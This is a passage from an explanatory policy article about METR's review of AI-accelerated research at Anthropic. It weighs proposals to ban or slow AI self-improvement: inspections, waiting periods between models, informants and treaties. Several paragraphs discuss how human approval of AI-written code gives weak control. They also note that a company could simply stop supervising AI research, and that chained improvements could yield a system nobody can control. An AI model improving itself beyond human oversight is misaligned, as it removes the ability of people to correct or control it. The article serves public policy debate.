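METR looked for anything else that might slow progress over the next 12 months, including shortages of data, computing power for training or experiments, and ideas for better methods. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but said its view had changed several times as more information arrived. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic is therefore somewhere around the third stage, well short of the process that Khanna described on television.

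The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but said revealing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Capron had a similar worry about published cloning research. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

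METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Khanna also consulted METR about his bill, so METR has had contact with both sides of the argument.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's work considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two times, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Mowshowitz writes that the September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 claimed a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

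The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement but can matter a great deal under a rule. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the danger from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If experts with inside access cannot agree whether a company has crossed a threshold it set itself, a jury would struggle to convict anyone of crossing a similar one.

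### What an inspector could check

METR's visit was in some ways a trial run for an inspection. It showed that outsiders can get a reasonable idea of how much AI is contributing if a company opens its records and lends them its experts. METR needed eleven weeks to do this at one company, which had invited it in.

Testing products on sale would not be enough. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included along with its public ones. Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October.

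An inspector inside an AI laboratory could read logs of training runs, see how much the company spends on AI agents, and check which code changes a person had approved. The approvals would be weak evidence of human control, because an engineer who adds eight times as much code and spends the same time reviewing it gives each line an eighth of the attention. An officer who hurriedly approves a long list of military targets has the same problem.

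Starting a large training run is the closest equivalent to implanting a cloned embryo. Such a run needs thousands of chips for weeks, leaves records and starts on a known date. A law could require a named person to approve the design of each large run, and forbid companies from starting a run that an AI system designed alone. The law would not cover improvements made without a large run, such as better software around a finished model, and the named person might approve a design without understanding it.

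A ban on only the last stage would be particularly hard to enforce. If a company's AI already does nearly all the research under supervision, the company needs only to stop supervising it, using the same chips, code and models. In human cloning, by contrast, producing a child from a cloned embryo still requires a woman to carry it for nine months.

Informants could help enforce a ban, as they might with cloning. A leading AI laboratory has hundreds of researchers, whereas 26 people knew of He Jiankui's project from the inside. Khanna says that many engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic support him. But employees can report a violation only if they know what counts as one, and if AI takes over a little more work each month, they may never see an obvious moment to call a regulator.

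### Speed limits proposed by the companies

Amodei wants to slow self-improvement without banning it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the legislative outline he published on 30 November. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. The government could block models that failed independent safety tests, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

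The waiting period avoids having to define self-improvement, because an inspector would mainly have to compare dates. Its effect would depend on how much each model's development relies on the previous model. Anthropic's three internal models appeared roughly six weeks apart. If each had needed the previous one's help from the start, a wait of 60 to 90 days would have cut the number of generations from nearly nine a year to about three. But a company could keep using an older model during the wait and lose only the extra speed of the newest one. An inspector would also have to check that nobody was secretly using the new model to write training code.

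Anthropic says it has delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its makers intend). OpenAI has described raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) supported Amodei's earlier call for a voluntary slowdown, while Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

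Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would give up great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Casar replied that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and a rule that slows every company equally would suit it better than a ban on work it already depends on. This interest is a reason for legislators to ask whether the waiting period is long enough, though it does not make the proposal a bad one.

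### Few laboratories, strong demand

Khanna's agency would concentrate on four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. That is very few places to inspect, even with the main Chinese developers added. But these companies own the premises, employ the researchers and keep the records. Someone trying to clone a person needs the help of a clinic whose staff may refuse, whereas an AI company could break the ban without outside help, except perhaps from a supplier of computing power.

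Demand for self-improving AI is much stronger than demand for human cloning was. OpenAI says it is making good progress towards an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028. Richard Seed, who wanted to clone humans in 1998, worked outside the main institutions, whereas the companies that plan to automate AI research lead their industry. Their researchers would gain a tool that does the dull parts of their job, so a ban would affect their daily work.

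Few members of the public know what recursive self-improvement is. It has no visible victims, and most of its early stages look like office software. Lau and colleagues report that over half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but the question was not about self-improvement. Alarm is most common among people close to the work. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September because he thought the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

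A single violation of a ban could do no harm or an enormous amount. An AI system that improves a training method by 2 per cent may only make a chatbot cheaper, but a long chain of such improvements could produce a system that nobody can control. METR is concerned that faster research could make dangerous abilities appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them. Nobody can tell in advance which improvement to stop, so a ban that tolerated small violations might tolerate all of them.

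### Objections to a ban

Reason's objection that the Sanders and Casar bill would outlaw current AI also applies to the bill's self-improvement trait. A court might debate whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but Reason notes that "automate" has no such qualifier. Casar could respond by writing a narrower bill, but one as narrow as Khanna's spoken definition would not restrict the current acceleration of research.

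Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, objected in September that rushing into rules would mean losing "the race to China". Khanna replies that China does not want to lose control of AI either, and that the risk is greater for a closed society. He wants a treaty to monitor the leading laboratories in both countries. Monitoring would require each government to let foreigners see how its companies improve AI, which is the information Anthropic refused to publish. Rivals might find the waiting period easier to verify, since inspectors could check dates without learning much about methods, but they would still need access to the computers.

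A ban could also stop work that makes AI safer. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to study alignment as well as make models more capable, and the trait forbidden by the Sanders and Casar bill covers all kinds of AI research. Legislators could exempt safety research, but the same system could do both kinds of work, so an inspector would have to judge what each experiment was for. The check that Anthropic dropped would have given METR some evidence of how the company divides its resources between safety and capabilities research.

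Others may say the evidence is too weak to justify prison sentences, because some of METR's estimates showed almost no acceleration. But METR also listed reasons its estimates might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen further. The tests are becoming less informative as models approach full marks, so waiting may not bring better evidence.

Waiting would also make a ban cost companies more. Governments banned human cloning before any clinic earned money from it. For now, a law against unaided self-improvement would block companies' plans before they have a product to lose. If Todd's forecast is right, that will change around the end of 2027, less than a year after the new Congress meets.
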